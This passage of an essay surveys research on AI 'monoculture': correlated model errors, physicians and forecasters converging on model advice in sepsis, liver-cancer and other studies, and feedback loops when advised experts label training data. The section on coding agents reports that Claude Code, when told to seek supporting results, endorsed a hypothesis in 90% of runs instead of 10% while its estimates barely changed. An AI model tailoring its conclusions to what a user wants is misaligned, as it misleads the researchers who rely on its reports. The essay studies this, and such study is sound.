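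That figure is less damning than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who picked probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors correlated at 0.86 if half the events happened. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the earlier research measured errors the same way.

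In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that estimates of excess correlation between models depend heavily on the baseline. Hard questions alone can make judges appear to share a bias, as with the materials scientists who judged flat bands. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess correlation among 72 language models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

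The result also depends on which models are included. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found little excess correlation, because the method treated any question those models all missed as a hard one. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models.

The cause of shared errors may not matter for a panel of doctors. Suppose three doctors are always right on the easy half of their cases and right 60% of the time on the rest. Their majority vote would be right only 82.4% of the time, even though none of them copied anyone.

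Models differ more on contested medical decisions. Landon and colleagues tested six models on four hospital cases. The models disagreed on all four, splitting four to two on a blood transfusion, for instance, and no two consistently gave the same advice. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight models give to patient autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm and justice. Most models fell within the range of the physicians surveyed, but the models differed from one another. A hospital that buys one model for all its doctors would get only that model's priorities.

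The same model can also advise two doctors differently. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that when models received a clinician's reasoning, their lists of diagnoses moved towards it. In one published case, the lists shared an average of 3.3 more diagnoses with the clinician's. This preserves differences between doctors, but it can also confirm a doctor's mistake.

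### How often professionals follow the advice

People often reject advice that contradicts them. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time.

Doctors in a more recent experiment followed language models more readily. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Those who were initially wrong adopted the model's correct advice 64% of the time. When doctors thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 92% when they saw no such support.

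To see how these rates could affect the ten-specialist case, suppose a large profession splits 60/40 and a model always recommends surgery.

| Drug supporters who give in to the advice | Profession choosing surgery | Chance that two specialists disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 48% |
| 34% | 74% | 39% |
| 64% | 86% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The middle rates come from questions with right answers, and specialists may hold a considered view of surgical risk more firmly than a diagnosis. Still, a profession can lose half its disagreement even if more than a third of the dissenters ignore the model.

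### Whether doctors' decisions converge

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials of doctors using AI, and these trials report average performance. The average can rise whether doctors start choosing the same treatment or choose better treatments that still differ from one another.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, come closer to measuring the spread. They gave 228 American critical-care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had them choose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs. Without AI, the physicians' choices covered an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase was about the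 same for good and poor advice.

Two randomly chosen doctors would thus both pick the model's plan roughly 7% of the time, up from less than 1%. The doctors showed some convergence, but most still chose a different plan, and many used the recommendation as a starting point. If they had always followed it, 31.8% of their decisions would have been among those a panel of five experts rated best. The actual figure was 56.3%, partly because doctors moved to a neighbouring plan when the advice was poor. Unaided doctors reached 47.1%, but the difference between aided and unaided doctors was not statistically significant.

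Showing other physicians two or three options instead of one recommendation did not make them more independent. They chose a listed plan 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided doctors, and their decisions were about as good. Some were frustrated by opposing suggestions given with similar confidence.

Two other sources report convergence more directly. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) found less variability between doctors who used a model for liver-cancer decisions. Junior doctors' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 73.0%, while more experienced doctors' accuracy changed little. In one case, a doctor first favoured destroying a small tumour in place, and the model recommended surgical removal. But the reduced variability seems to be in accuracy and speed, and equally accurate doctors can still choose differently for particular patients. *A Systematic Review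 of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a study in which junior doctors' median agreement with a panel of World Health Organization experts rose from a kappa of 0.7 to 0.8 after they used a support tool.

Spiro compared forecasts made just before ChatGPT's launch with forecasts made about three months after it, on 179 questions that were open at the launch, and found no detectable shift towards the models' views. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also used the forecasters' combined predictions, so it could not show whether individuals' forecasts had become more alike.

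Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, offers arguments about law but no measurements. He warns that courts relying on one system could turn a shared error into precedent. He describes an American judge who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan". ChatGPT described the sled but left out the regional meaning, a woollen hat. Judges who all asked ChatGPT the same question could overlook the same minority usage.

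### Data analysis, code and research

Models can vary a good deal in how they carry out a task. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeat a study in which 73 human teams had analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent ran the study 20 times. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code produced nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

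Claude Code's conclusions were less robust than its estimates. When the researchers told it to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that endorsed the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. Scientists who share an agent might therefore keep disagreeing because each gets the conclusion they asked for, but this disagreement wouldn't help anyone find the answer.

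Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to data-science competitions between 2019 and 2026. Programmers often set an arbitrary number, called a seed, to make random steps repeatable. Among programs that set a seed, the share using the number 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 92% by May 2026. Variable names and routine code also became more alike, but Burtch found no overall convergence in how people approached the problems.

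Burtch's explanation is that choices left to the model converge, while those people make themselves stay varied. A surgeon who has decided to operate and asks a model to write the referral letter lets the model choose only the wording, whereas one who asks what to do lets it choose the treatment. Competitions also reward people for trying something different, an incentive that doctors mostly lack.

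Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated a community of 100 researchers who each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about their methods. An AI can advise on ten of these decisions, and it recommends the choices of the currently most successful researcher. Researchers accept the advice only if it improves their own results, but asking for it uses up a turn they could have used to explore.

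This adviser reduced the variety of methods by 25% on average. It improved the final results only when the ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten and researchers used it in moderation. Otherwise, it often made no difference or did harm. Highly capable communities often did better at first but worse later, because everyone settled too soon on a mediocre solution. Advice fitted to each researcher's other decisions worked much better, but the simulation gave the adviser exact information about which change would help, which no real adviser has.

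### The case for a shared model

Much variation between professionals does patients no good. In the sepsis experiment, the expert panel rated between one and four treatments per patient as best, while unaided doctors between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per patient. With that much variation, a patient's treatment depends on who is on duty. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that a model used in everyday practice reduced physician-judged treatment errors by 12.7%. The physicians judging often disagreed about whether a doctor had made an error (a kappa of 0.26), so some of the "errors" may have been defensible choices, but a reduction like this is still a real benefit.

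Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objections to monoculture fail or are not decisive. Their main example is hiring, where critics fear that an applicant whom one algorithm rejects will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. This reply doesn't apply to medicine, where nothing limits how many patients can receive the same wrong advice. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work.

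They take the loss of independent information more seriously. In their simulations, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one of equal quality. A single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. A medical version would need the specialists' separate judgments as inputs, which a majority label does not preserve. Averaging would help only with questions of fact, not with how to weigh a risk.

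Hedden and Raghavan find one objection to monoculture most compelling, which is that people in it may stop trying alternatives. Suppose drugs work for 70% of patients and surgery for 60%, and doctors abandon drugs if at least two of the first three patients do badly. If all hospitals follow one shared record, they all abandon the better treatment 21.6% of the time. If five hospitals keep separate records, all five abandon it only about once in 2,000 times. Hedden and Raghavan prove a more general result, but they add that a little variety among users can supply enough exploration. In medicine, randomised trials and doctors who ignore the advice both provide that variety.

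### What consensus-based training contributes

These studies concern shared models in general, and none isolates the effect of training on majority labels or averaged scores. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, training on human feedback and similar designs may cause correlated errors, but does not separate their effects. Programmers already favoured the number 42 before ChatGPT, so a model could have learned that preference from ordinary text without any labels.

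Consensus-based training could still matter a great deal, because sharing a model doesn't have to shrink a minority. In the table above, the model always recommends surgery. If it instead recommended surgery in 60% of conversations and drugs in 40%, and 34% of specialists gave in to advice they disagreed with, the profession would stay at 60/40, since equal numbers would switch each way. This is hardly ideal, as some specialists would abandon a considered view because of a random draw.

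In a direct test, researchers would train two versions of the same base model, one on majority labels and the other on every specialist's vote. They would randomly assign doctors to use one version or no model, then measure how often two doctors in the same group choose differently and how good their choices are.

### When advised experts label the next model's data

Experts who consult models may also supply the labels for later ones. Suppose specialists see the current model's recommendation of surgery before they vote, and 34% of those who favour drugs vote for surgery instead. A 60/40 split in favour of surgery is then recorded as 74/26. If the specialists' private views stay the same, the next round also produces 74/26. If the advice changes their minds, or trainees learn from it, the minority keeps shrinking, to 17% in the next round and 11.5% in the one after.

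The evidence covers separate steps of this loop. Cox reported that people hired to train AI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, and in the sepsis experiment physicians moved towards a model's plan even when it was poor. Neither source covers what happens when a new model is trained on the resulting judgments, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Developers can also bypass experts by using a model as the grader. In the primary-care study, GPT-4.1's ratings of patient histories were within one point of a physician's 87.0% of the time, while two physicians' ratings were that close only 77.8% of the time. A grader that gave middling scores would have the same advantage, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the model is the better judge. If one physician gives a 2 and another a 4, for example, a 3 is within one point of both.

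Sivaraman and colleagues did not show their expert panel any AI output while it rated the treatments. A developer can take the same precaution by recording each specialist's verdict before showing the AI's advice, and storing it alongside the verdict given afterward. The procedure Berger and colleagues propose would produce such labels during ordinary work, since the first doctor judges every case without seeing the AI's answer.
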